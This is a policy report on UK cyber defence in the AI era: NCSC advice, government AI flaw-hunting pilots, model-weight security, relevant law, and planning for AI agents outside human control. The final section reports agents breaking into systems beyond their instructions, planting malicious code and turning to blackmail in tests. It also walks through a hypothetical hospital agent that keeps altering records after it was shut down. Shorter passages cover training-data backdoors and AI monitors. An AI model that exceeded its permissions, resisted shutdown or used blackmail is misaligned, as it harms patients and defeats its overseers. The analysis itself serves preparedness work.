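| Installation | Finds unpatched machines faster | Helps to list and rank the machines, but testing and downtime remain slow |

A patch fixes a flaw but also shows attackers where it was. They can compare the old and new versions of the program and build an attack on everyone who has not yet updated. This used to take an expert some time, but AI models are good at it. People who find a flaw often give the software's maker about 90 days to write a patch before they publish the details. This practice was safer when very few others could have found the same flaw in the meantime.

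Installing an update is usually the slowest stage. A hospital, for example, has to find out which machines run the software, check that the update does not break a scanner, and choose a time when a ward can manage without its computers. The checks matter because a faulty update can cause an outage by itself, as in July 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. AI can help list the machines, but the hospital still has to wait for a suitable time.

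Suppose the attackers behind WannaCry had needed three days after the patch was released instead of 59. Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard, gives organisations 14 days to install patches for serious flaws. A hospital that took the full 14 days would have been exposed to the attack for 11 of them. If AI had helped the hospital patch in seven days, it would still have been exposed for four. The hospital would be worse off than in 2017 despite patching faster, because the attackers would have sped up more.

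In its newest advice, a blog post of 1 December 2026, the NCSC asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Cyber Essentials allows 14 days because it sets a minimum that a small firm can meet, but a company director could reasonably ask which figure to follow. The NCSC would do well to shorten the Cyber Essentials period for internet-facing systems.

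### What the NCSC does at each stage

Before anyone has published a flaw, the NCSC can only help organisations prepare. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told them to get ready for a "patch wave", a rush of updates expected as AI uncovers many hidden flaws in quick succession. Some systems will never get those updates because their makers have stopped supporting them. "We can't patch everything," Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said at a London conference in June (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*). Asked for the one thing an organisation should do, Chichester recommended rehearsing for an attack.

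The December advice therefore begins with taking systems off the internet. An attacker who can't reach a machine from outside has to break in somewhere else first, which gives the machine's owner time. The NCSC wants owners to know which systems must stay connected, maintain them fast enough, notice suspicious activity, and be able to isolate and recover them. It advises owners to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system they can't scan, patch or monitor, and until then to assume that someone may already have broken into it. It then recommends passkeys, which replace passwords and are harder to phish, and tested backups. Little of this is specific to AI. The NCSC also thinks that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, so a board that once accepted the risk of an old server may need to reconsider.

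Once a flaw is public, the NCSC can give more specific warnings through Early Warning, its free service for UK organisations. An organisation registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC checks them against information from its own, commercial and public sources. If an address appears in a list of infected machines, or seems to run software with a known flaw, the NCSC sends the organisation a message. The service cannot monitor activity inside a network, and it does not help a company that has not registered or that leaves the message unread over a weekend. As attackers get faster, unread messages will become a bigger weakness than the quality of the information.

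Public bodies get closer attention from the government's Vulnerability Monitoring Service, which continuously scans the internet-facing systems of departments, councils and health bodies for known weaknesses. The Record's *After years of government cyber trouble, UK turns to automated scanning* reported that officials credited the service with greatly reducing the time taken to fix some of the most serious ones. The service deals with the stage where defenders lose most time, though it is a less glamorous use of automation than an AI agent that hunts for unknown flaws.

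During an attack, the NCSC helps the victim understand who got in and how, shares what it learns with other likely targets, and brings in the police and other departments. Private companies do most of the repair. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC gave support in fewer than one in five of the cases reported to it. That proportion is manageable while most reports are minor. In November, The Record quoted the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying there was a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" within months. If Horne is right, the NCSC will have to turn away victims it would have helped before, because it cannot train incident handlers that quickly.

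In spring 2026, Dan Jarvis, speaking in Glasgow as security minister, announced £90 million over three years to strengthen cyber resilience, mainly in small and medium-sized firms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. The UK has about five and a half million such firms, so an equal share would be roughly £5 a year each. For larger companies, the government instead wrote to the heads of more than 180 leading businesses, asking them to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge, a public promise to make security the board's responsibility and meet basic standards. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed, according to *Cyber chief* (2026), its news release about its November warning, but replacing old technology costs a company far more than signing a pledge.

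### The pilots that found more than 1,000 flaws

The government has also used frontier models on its own systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes the best-documented trial. The centre was a partnership between the NCSC and the former science department. Once a week for a month, it gathered staff from nine government organisations in one room and asked them to use frontier models to look for flaws in code that the government had already published. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked alongside them.

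To scan code with a commercial model, a department normally has to send it to the company that runs the model. Officials had already checked the chosen code before publishing it, so sending it to an AI company needed little further review. Attackers can also read published code, which was another reason to search it first.

The organisers let each team build its own method. One team passed each collection of code through six AI agents in turn, and each agent had to challenge the previous agent's conclusions. One agent, for example, lowered the rating of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line by hand. Another team first ran conventional scanning programs, then used the models to work out how an attacker might combine several small weaknesses. A third wrote reusable instructions for the model, based on an audit of hundreds of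 services, so that different staff would search in the same way.

The teams reported 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let an outsider bypass a login, see private data or run programs on government machines. Departments fixed all the critical ones, and nobody found evidence that attackers had used any of the 407. Model usage fees came to £13,000, or about £32 per finding. This excludes staff time, which probably cost far more.

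One of the worst flaws was in the code for an important digital service. The code was kept on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub can run automated tasks when someone proposes a change, and it has protections against proposals from strangers. Here, a comment on a proposal could also start a task, and the protections did not cover comments. A stranger could have hidden a command in a comment, and the government's automated system would have run it. The attacker might then have stolen the system's passwords and approved malicious changes to the service.

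The government could repair this flaw in one place. A flaw like the one WannaCry exploited is much harder to fix, because the repair has to reach every hospital that runs the software. The pilot therefore tested AI where defenders already have the most control, and its results are of little use for predicting how fast a water company can update its pumps.

The 407 findings include every level of severity, and some were harmless because other protections already covered them. The published account does not give the number of false alarms, or compare the models with conventional scanners or with experts given the same month. The centre reported that the models could follow a weakness from one service into another, which it said traditional scanners cannot do. This advantage is plausible, but without a comparison it is unclear how many of the 407 findings depended on it.

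Two of the centre's lessons probably matter more than the total. Agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them, so a badly planned search only added to the work of a tired security team. With a well-designed process, many models somewhat behind the frontier scanned code about as well as the best ones. That helps a council with a small budget, but it also helps criminals, who can do much of this work with an open-weight model.

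The second pilot is harder to assess. In October the Cabinet Office said that two pilots had together identified and fixed more than 1,000 "potential" vulnerabilities and helped to detect threats, but it did not explain how the second one worked. It may have been the second phase that the centre had planned, with more departments, more models and code that the government keeps private. On 1 December The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) put the number at 1,300 across 18 departments. The Chinese technology site IT之家's account of the same story, *英国政府用AI对计算机系统进行安全测试，揪出1300多个安全漏洞* (2026) (roughly, "UK government tests its computer systems with AI and finds more than 1,300 flaws"), named the project as Dromos. If the 1,300 includes the first pilot's findings, the later work added about 900.

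The i Paper said the number raised serious concerns about the systems people rely on. The concern is fair, but the number is weak evidence for it, because departments find more flaws when they look harder, and one that found none might not have looked. The public would learn more from how long the serious flaws had existed and how many days each department took to fix them.

### The plan for a national cyber shield

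In the same Glasgow speech, Jarvis said the government was "laying the groundwork" for what officials call the national cyber shield, and asked AI companies to help build it. The aim was for AI to find and repair software flaws across the country at machine speed. Jarvis called it "a generational endeavour" and did not think the state could buy it off the shelf.

In July the NCSC described part of the design, in which "red" agents search a network for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend it in real time by detecting and containing intruders, Futurescot reported. By the autumn it had a formal programme "to build agentic detection, analysis and response" (NCSC, *Cyber Shield*, 2026). The plan covers government networks and critical national infrastructure.

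The most useful criticism of the idea comes from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who wrote in September that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the reasoning. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the malware runs and makes contact, so it can keep trying until it sees that signal. A defender has no equivalent, since a night without incidents may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. Mistakes are also much more damaging for the defender, who works on live systems. A failed attempt wastes a few pounds of an attacker's computing, but one bad firewall rule written by a defender's agent can stop a company from trading.

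Chismon suggested judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An agent could already safely disconnect an office laptop that is sending data abroad overnight, because this affects one person and is easy to reverse. A person should still decide whether to change the rules on the network that links a hospital's laboratory to its wards, because the change might put patients at risk before anyone notices. Organisations can also start with tasks that don't change any systems, such as having AI summarise intelligence for human analysts.

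Chismon argues that defenders cannot yet hand decisions about their systems to software. This is compatible with the NCSC's view that owning those systems gives defenders a structural advantage.

The government has also said little about consent. The NCSC can deploy agents on departments' networks if ministers agree, but private companies run most of the country's power and water, and the NCSC has no authority to change their systems. A company might well refuse to let an NCSC agent alter the controls of a power station, particularly if it is unclear who would pay for a mistake. Each company would have to agree terms, or Parliament would have to compel it to accept the agents.

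For now, the shield is best thought of as a research programme. The NCSC promised a research agenda on the unsolved problems, and Chismon told organisations that they "cannot risk just waiting for agentic defence to roll in and protect them". An organisation that delayed replacing old equipment because it expected the shield would be taking that risk.

### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

In early November 2026, officials were still warning of a wave of attacks that had not arrived. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in several sectors since September.

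Attackers were using what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion with ordinary hacking tools. The frameworks were meant for security staff testing their own networks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, wrote that the most common one was Artex, which reportedly played a part in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it. The frameworks need a model to direct them, and attackers were using cheap open models or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. The resellers weaken an important safeguard, because a hacker whose account is banned can rent someone else's.

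According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. The tools instead reduced the effort involved, because an agent works faster than a person, tries every possible way in, learns immediately from failure and costs little to run. An access key that a programmer left in a public file might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes.

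The NCSC also said that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. This is probably true, and fits the finding that most incidents at large organisations begin in a few familiar ways. But it covers only what the NCSC has seen, and noisy attacks and attacks on organisations with poor security are more likely to reach its records. The current frameworks are noisy, making so many attempts that a defender can easily spot them, and the NCSC expects that quieter ones may follow. Good practice could also have prevented most of WannaCry's damage, but the attack still harmed hospitals.

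The rise is hard to reconcile with reports in early November that there had been none. The attacks may have increased during November, or officials may have needed some weeks to recognise them for what they were. AI-assisted attacks may also have replaced ordinary ones, leaving the total almost unchanged. The NCSC gave no number or baseline, so it is impossible to choose between these explanations. It should publish a quarterly count of the cases in which it found an agentic framework.

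The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and linked about three-quarters of them to hostile states, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*. In the year to August it rated 80 incidents of any kind as nationally significant, so most of the infrastructure cases must have fallen below that level. Neither count shows how many attackers used AI.

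A week after its report on the frameworks, the NCSC responded to AISI's tests of the newest models with a stronger judgement. KBY Technologies reported that the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that those models could break into a proportion of British company networks, particularly ones that fall short of the NCSC's basic standards. This judgement is of limited use because "possible" is not on the government's probability yardstick and "a proportion" could mean 2% or 40%. The NCSC also expected open models to reach similar ability during 2027, when attackers would no longer need a reseller.

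A guest commentary for RUSI argued that once attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still make a difference, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment, and insiders. Insiders are a particular worry for AI developers.

### Protecting the companies that build the models

An AI developer's most valuable asset is usually its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Training can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, but the files that hold the weights can be copied for almost nothing. A thief would also get the model without the developer's filters, so a single theft would in effect make even the most closely guarded model open-weight for whoever held the copy.

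Model weight files are large, which makes them harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits traffic leaving the computers that hold the model to one megabit per second, the same copy takes about three months, which is long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic announced limits like this in 2025. They don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, or protect the ideas behind the model, which an engineer could write down in a notebook.

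In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. The engineer had copied files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. Because the engineer had permission to see the files, better software patching would not have prevented the theft. A rival can also imitate a model without stealing anything, by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. Developers call this distillation, and the main defence is to detect the accounts used to ask the questions.

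Sabotage gets less attention than theft. An intruder who can alter training data might train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then to do something harmful, such as inserting a security hole into any code it writes. The developer would probably miss this in testing unless somebody guessed the phrase. Sabotage might be worse than theft for a government that is starting to use AI to check its own code.

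Two bodies within the intelligence agencies advise companies on these dangers. The NCSC covers computers and networks. In November 2023 it published guidelines for secure AI development with its American counterpart, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation, and recommend that developers treat the model, its data and its third-party software as assets to protect. The National Protective Security Authority, which is part of MI5, covers people and buildings. It can advise companies on how a foreign intelligence service approaches an engineer at a conference, how to check staff before giving them access, and how to lay out an office to keep visitors away from important machines. The two bodies also publish *Secure Innovation*, a set of guides for young technology companies, which recommends that a board member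 take charge of security and that founders find out who is behind an investor's money.

This advice suits a 30-person start-up that has never thought about espionage. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, can call on one of the best security teams in the world and probably needs something different from the state, such as a warning that a particular group is targeting a particular employee. MI5 and GCHQ may well give such warnings in private, but they seldom confirm them, so outsiders cannot judge how well this part of the system works. The agencies' reach is also limited because most leading developers are American and keep their best models mainly in the United States, where the FBI would lead the investigation of a theft.

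The British bodies that test models are also possible targets. AISI depends on developers' trust, and it holds records of how testers got past developers' safeguards, which would be useful to a criminal. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their own research platform.

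The Laboratory for AI Security Research works on problems that advice cannot yet solve, such as how to detect a sabotaged model. The government announced it in November 2024, with an initial £8.2 million, to study both how hostile states use AI and how to protect AI systems from those states. Its members include GCHQ, the NCSC, AISI, the Ministry of Defence's scientists and universities such as Oxford and Queen's University Belfast, and it has invited companies to join. The initial funding was about an eighth of what AISI now spends in a year, which is small given that every other use of AI in government depends on AI security.

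### Where advice ends and the law begins

The AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, which the government published in January 2025 with 13 principles for securing AI systems, is as voluntary as the NCSC's guidelines. Other measures do bind companies, though few of them have AI developers mainly in mind:

| Measure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| NCSC and National Protective Security Authority advice | Nobody |
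| AI Cyber Security Code of Practice | Nobody |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Buyers of companies and assets that matter to national security |
| Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services and some digital firms |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Would add data centres, IT contractors and critical suppliers |

The investment law is the strongest of these for a British AI company. Anyone who wants to buy more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive areas, including AI, has to tell the government first, and the deal is void without approval. For up to five years after a deal, ministers can also examine smaller stakes that bring influence over a company, and purchases of assets such as designs or software. They can impose conditions, block a deal or undo it. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing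 technology to a Chinese company. A model's weights could also count as an asset.

The intelligence agencies advise on these reviews. They can tell ministers that a buyer has hidden links to a foreign army, but the minister decides. The law came too late for the most important deal in British AI, Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. It also covers only transactions, so a hostile state that can't buy a company may still try to recruit one of its engineers, and a small investor with no formal influence may learn a lot from informal conversations with the founders.

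The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend the 2018 regulations. It would require organisations to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full account within 72 hours. Fines for the worst breaches could reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The NCSC would receive the reports, but regulators such as Ofgem, which oversees energy companies, would investigate and impose the fines. This would largely preserve the NCSC's role as an adviser, though a company may speak less freely to it during an attack if the regulator is getting the same information.

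The part of the original bill most relevant to AI developers is probably the one on data centres. Large data centres in the UK would have to meet security duties, which would give some protection to models stored there even though the bill does not mention them. The October amendment might also cover the developers themselves. Ministers were also considering how organisations should report near misses. The details will matter because a company that expects a fine has a strong incentive not to classify an event as a near miss.

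The bill was still with the House of Lords in mid-October 2026, according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026). Peers were due to hold a major vote on 24 November. The Commons has to agree to any changes the Lords make. Much of the detail will come later in secondary legislation, so companies are unlikely to face all the new duties until some time after the bill passes.

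Under existing law, a developer that discovers the theft of a frontier model has no specific duty to tell the NCSC, and the bill may not change that. Data-protection law requires a report within 72 hours if personal information has leaked, but a model's weights would not normally count as personal information. The company would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the NCSC might learn of the theft only when the stolen model was used in an attack. A duty to report the theft or sabotage of a frontier model, in confidence and without an automatic penalty, would place little burden on developers and give the agencies time to warn likely victims.

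## Planning for AI systems that act outside human control

Reuters reported that McCallum, in his speech of 13 October 2026, described AI as a risk in itself, apart from anything terrorists or hostile states might do with it. He said history had given people "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are", a remark Constantin quotes at the start of her report.

The worry behind this planning is misalignment. A system more intelligent than the people in charge becomes dangerous when it is also misaligned and they cannot predict or counter what it does. Superior intelligence is not dangerous on its own, since ministers routinely take advice from people cleverer than themselves.

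McCallum's wording, though, implies a more capable system than it takes to act outside human control. In 2025 he called systems that escape oversight a potential future risk. By the time he spoke again, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had already acted beyond their instructions, and none of them had to be smarter than its operators. They worked quickly, for hours or days, and nobody was watching closely enough. A security service that plans only for superhuman systems will miss incidents like these.

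### When nobody intends the harm

MI5 mostly investigates people. Its officers narrow the list of suspects by asking who would want to do something and who would be able to. Motive is no help if nobody wanted the thing done. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government portal. Asking who stood to gain would not have identified the agent. The closest thing to a motive was the task somebody had given it. Analysts can't list the suspects in advance, but they can find out which agents are running inside British hospitals and power companies, and what those agents have permission to access.

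Deterrence depends on fear of the consequences, and an AI agent has no reason to fear prison or sanctions. Threats might backfire, since some models in the experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues turned to blackmail under pressure. Governments can still deter the people responsible for the agent, since a developer that expects to pay for the damage will probably monitor its agents more carefully. Strong defences also work regardless of the intruder's motives.

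Attributing a cyber attack could become easier or much harder when an AI agent carries it out. After an ordinary attack, investigators work back from a hacked machine to a group, and then to the government that pays it, which can take months. A commercial AI developer can compare the times of an intrusion with its records and perhaps find the customer's account within hours. If the model is open-weight, the developer has no such records, and investigators have only the server and whoever paid for it. They could also blame the wrong party, because an intrusion by an agent outside human control may look a lot like a Russian or Chinese one. That risk is one argument for crisis hotlines between governments.

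Nobody can recruit an AI agent as an informant, but the engineers who run it may notice odd behaviour long before anyone in government does. Approaching them in secret would be unwise. MI5 routinely uses covert sources in terrorist cells, but it would lose the trust of other companies if it were found to have one in a law-abiding AI company. An open channel that protects employees who report concerns would produce much of the same information. Software can also do part of an informant's job. According to the House of Lords Library, AISI's control team designs arrangements in which one AI system flags another's suspicious behaviour for a person to check.

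The equivalent of arresting an AI agent is to cut off its access to computing power, passwords or the network, which can be quicker than arresting a person. But unlike a person, an agent may be running on several machines at once, so stopping it on one doesn't prove that it has stopped on the others.

Negotiators keep a kidnapper talking to gain time and learn what the kidnapper wants. The operator of an AI agent should try telling it to stop, since it may obey, but its answers are poor evidence of what it will do next, as the doctored posts in AISI's July incident showed. The important negotiations are with the developer and the companies whose servers the agent is using.

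Technical methods therefore carry over fairly well to AI agents, but methods that depend on human psychology work only on the people around the agent. This suggests that the NCSC and AISI should handle the response. A hostile state could release an agent deliberately and call it an accident, and MI5 is better placed to find out whether a person is behind it.

### Whether existing law covers an AI agent

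Parliament did not write the agencies' statutes with AI agents in mind, and no court appears to have ruled on how the statutes apply to them. Any view of what the statutes cover is therefore an inference from their wording.

The threats listed in the *Security Service Act 1989*, such as espionage and sabotage, all involve people. But the words "in particular" before the list show that these are only examples of MI5's general function, so MI5 can probably act against an uncontrolled AI system if the danger is serious enough. Lord Hoffmann's judgment in *Rehman* (2001) supports this reading, because it defined national security as "the security of the United Kingdom and its people". A pandemic would also fit that definition, yet few people would expect MI5 to lead on pandemics, so the law seems to allow MI5 to work on uncontrolled AI without making it the obvious body to do so.

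MI5's other functions are a worse fit. It is allowed to protect the country's economic well-being only against the actions or intentions of "persons" abroad. An AI agent that wrecks a company's accounts without anyone directing it probably isn't covered.

The function of supporting the police against serious crime has a similar gap. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, the basic hacking offence requires a person who intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. If an AI agent breaks into a system and its user neither wanted nor expected this, there may be no offender. A user who saw what was happening and let it continue would be in a much weaker legal position.

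To read an agent's communications or search the machine it runs on, the agencies normally need a warrant under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. To disable the agent, they would probably rely on the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* instead, because hacking warrants under the 2016 Act are for obtaining information. The powers differ in how well they suit an agent on a rented server abroad:

| Power | What the authorisation can cover | Likely fit (inference) |
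|---|---|---|
| Interception warrant, 2016 Act | People, organisations, premises, or groups with a shared purpose or activity | Poor if the user is unknown, since an agent is not a legal person and a data centre carries thousands of other customers' traffic |
| Hacking warrant to obtain information, 2016 Act | Equipment that belongs to someone, is in a certain place, or serves a particular activity | Good, since the activity could be running the agent |
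| Property warrant, 1994 Act | Interference with specified property | Fair, but officials have to specify the property, and the agent may be running elsewhere too |
| Authorisation for acts abroad, 1994 Act | Acts overseas by MI6 or GCHQ | Good in British law, but no defence in foreign courts |

The 2016 Act applies to AI agents more readily than its lists of persons and premises suggest. Its definition of a communication includes signals "between things", so an agent's traffic counts as communication even if no human reads it. A hacking warrant based on an activity would also help if the agent were found on a machine nobody knew about.

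Speed should not be a major obstacle. Warrants under the 2016 Act normally need approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner (a senior judge). In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant first, and the commissioner then has three working days to approve or refuse it.

The bigger difficulty is other countries' law, because an authorisation under the 1994 Act protects British officials only from liability in the UK. Since 2018 the British government has argued that international law has no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace, but France and others disagree. Hacking a server in an allied country such as the Netherlands without asking its government would also be hard to justify, especially if a phone call to the hosting company would be enough.

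### The incidents so far

The agent in the Australian case ran on an experimental OpenAI model, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026), which draws on a *Guardian* report. The agent gained non-public access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. The Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider break-in.

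The intrusion happened in June, and the Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

The delay is more worrying than the damage. A legal duty to report would have solved most of the problem if OpenAI knew about the intrusion in June, but it would have changed very little if OpenAI found the intrusion only later, while going through old records. Either way, the portal's owners apparently did not detect the intruder themselves.

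On the day of McCallum's speech, OpenAI gave evidence to the House of Commons committee on business and science. Asked about rogue AI, its witness replied, "I cannot assure the committee," and the company told MPs that more incidents might come to light, as Constantin reports. A company can rule out further cases only if it has searched all its records with a reliable method, and agents produce enormous records. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

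The known case in Britain occurred in AISI's own cyber tests in July, when agents tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. In a statement of 7 September, Narayan grouped it with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic (UK Parliament, 2026). Agents had reached real systems that their operators never meant them to access, and in one case hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days.

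All of these incidents began in testing or development, and in some, the operators had deliberately reduced safeguards. Narayan told Parliament that existing best practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them. But the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. Both can be true if preventing the incidents depended on precautions around the agent. In that case, a hospital could meet those standards and still rely on an AI company with which it has no contract to take those precautions.

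None of the incidents is known to have been a full loss of control. They show that agents can cross boundaries and that people can be slow to find out. They are weaker evidence about how hard it would be to stop an agent once someone tries.

Narayan called a breach of Britain's own defences "likely, if not inevitable" in October. By November he was calling a serious breach "extremely likely" and warning that public bodies and companies were not ready for it, according to Stan (2026) in *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'*. Human attackers could cause such a breach, so his prediction does not imply that AI systems will act outside human control.

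### A hypothetical British case, hour by hour

Suppose a contractor manages appointments for six English hospital trusts, using an AI agent built on an American company's model. On the Friday evening before a bank holiday, a manager tells the agent to clear a backlog of clashing bookings by Tuesday. The agent starts changing records in systems it has no permission to use. Part of its work is running on rented servers in the Netherlands that nobody at the contractor knows about.

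| Time | What happens | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 (hour 0) | The agent starts to exceed its instructions | Nobody is monitoring it live |
| Friday 21:00 (hour 3) | A nurse finds errors in Saturday's operating list and calls the IT helpdesk | The helpdesk records a software fault |
| Saturday 00:00 (hour 6) | The contractor's on-call engineer shuts down the agent on the company's machines | The changes continue, and the engineer doesn't know why |
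| Saturday 02:00 (hour 8) | Two hospitals cancel operations, and one calls the NCSC | Investigators look for a human attacker |
| Saturday 06:00 (hour 12) | The NCSC works out that an agent is responsible and calls the developer in California | It is 10pm there on a Friday |
| Saturday 08:00 (hour 14) | The developer closes the contractor's account, and the changes stop | Nobody can yet say whether another copy is running on a different model |

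A nurse notices first and has no reason to think of AI. The helpdesk could have saved several hours by asking whether any AI agent had access to the operating lists. The contractor's engineer has better evidence at midnight, because the changes continue after the agent has supposedly stopped, but may be reluctant to wake anyone over what could be a fault in the company's own software.

The legal deadlines for reporting are too late to help. Under the 2018 regulations on essential services, a hospital trust has up to 72 hours to report an incident with a significant impact. A trust that learned of the incident at hour 3 would have until 9pm on Monday. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would move the deadline for a first report to 9pm on Saturday, still 13 hours after the developer closed the account. If the agent exposed patients' data, the contractor would also have to tell the hospitals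 promptly. The developer appears to have no specific duty under British law to tell anyone.

It is less clear who would lead. In a British emergency, the department responsible for the disrupted service normally takes charge, so here it would be the health department. The NCSC would handle the technical work, and the most senior people would meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee. But the AI minister, the Security Minister, the police and MI5's assessment centre would all have some claim to be involved. Officials could avoid a long argument by agreeing now that the NCSC will lead the technical response for the first 24 hours, whatever the cause. They could decide later whether an AI agent counts as an attacker.

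Everyone who can stop the agent quickly is outside central government. The contractor can turn off its own machines, the hospitals can disconnect their systems, the developer can close the account, and the Dutch hosting company can end the rental. Ministers have some reserve powers. Under the *Communications Act 2003*, they can direct the communications regulator, Ofcom, to order a network provider to suspend or restrict its service on grounds of national security or public safety. This might disconnect a British data centre, but it would probably disconnect many of its innocent customers too.

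The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* goes further and allows ministers to make temporary emergency regulations. One part of its definition of an emergency covers only war and terrorism, but another covers serious damage to human welfare, including disruption of health services, whether or not anyone intended it. By inference, ministers could use the Act to order a shutdown in the UK, though not in the Netherlands, if the disruption were bad enough and their existing powers too weak. Ministers did not use these powers even in the Covid-19 pandemic, so they would be unlikely to use them for the first time because of a disruption at two hospitals on a Saturday morning.

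A foreign developer may cooperate. The American company in this example has strong commercial reasons to help, and it stops the agent within two hours of the NCSC's call. That cooperation could still fail when Britain needs it. In September, the White House interrupted AISI's access to new models. A Chinese developer might not answer. Ministers could then try to block traffic between Britain and the developer's servers, but the agent connects from the Netherlands, so its traffic would not pass through Britain.

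If the model is open-weight, the agent cannot be cut off at hour 14, because it does not need the developer's servers and there is no account to close. The NCSC would have to find every machine running the agent and persuade each hosting company to act. Police forces have done something similar with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries jointly took over the servers behind a large botnet called Emotet, but only after a long investigation. Until the agent is stopped, the hospitals would have to disconnect the affected systems, work on paper and restore their records from backups. These hospital measures are the only part of the response that works in every version of the case, and they need no new law or permission from abroad.

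### What the proposals would change

The government had commissioned work on this problem well before the summer's incidents. RAND Europe, part of the American research organisation RAND, published *Strengthening emergency preparedness and response for AI loss of control incidents* in July 2025. The House of Lords Library summarises the report's recommendations on detection, escalation and containment.

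RAND Europe wanted governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. On the Friday night, a simple rule might have helped where a definition written to satisfy lawyers would not have. One such rule is to call the NCSC whenever an agent keeps acting after its operator has tried to stop it. The contractor's engineer could have applied that rule at midnight, two hours before anyone called the NCSC, and the NCSC would not have spent another four hours looking for a human attacker.

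A few hours can make a large difference if the damage spreads. Suppose the number of wrong records doubles every two hours. It would be eight times the original number at hour 6 (midnight) and 128 times at hour 14, so stopping the agent at midnight would have left one-sixteenth of the damage. If the damage grows steadily instead, the saving is smaller, but early detection still helps more than almost anything ministers could do later.

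The report recommended that developers have clear procedures for raising the alarm, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection. In the hospital case, the most useful procedure would be for the developer to give customers, in advance, a phone number that its staff answer at any hour. Whistleblower protection wouldn't help that night, but it could have helped months earlier if one of the developer's engineers had seen the same fault in testing and her managers had ignored it.

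RAND Europe advised developers to prepare containment measures that are rapid and flexible. Closing an account is a good example, but it fails with an open-weight model. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, has gone further by proposing to make cloud companies legally liable for escaped AI systems on their hardware. This would give the Dutch company a reason to look for the agent before the NCSC called, though it might also push hosting companies to inspect their customers' private work.

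The Center for AI Safety also recommends keeping autonomous AI out of critical services such as health, energy and water. That would have prevented the hypothetical incident, but it would also deny hospitals a tool that may shorten waiting lists. A better rule for now would let agents propose changes to operating lists and require a person to approve them. The Center's proposed international off switch is harder to picture in practice, because governments would have to agree on who may use it, attackers would try to trigger it, and it would not reach an open-weight model on someone's private machine.

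The Ada Lovelace Institute, like RAND Europe, supports mandatory reporting, and wants it to apply to developers of high-risk and general-purpose AI. Supporters of reporting sometimes do not distinguish an emergency call from a written report. The two need different deadlines, because the call has to happen within minutes and may be wrong, while the report helps other organisations to avoid the same failure. The government could require organisations to call as soon as they suspect that an agent is out of control, with no penalty for a false alarm, and allow them weeks to write the report.

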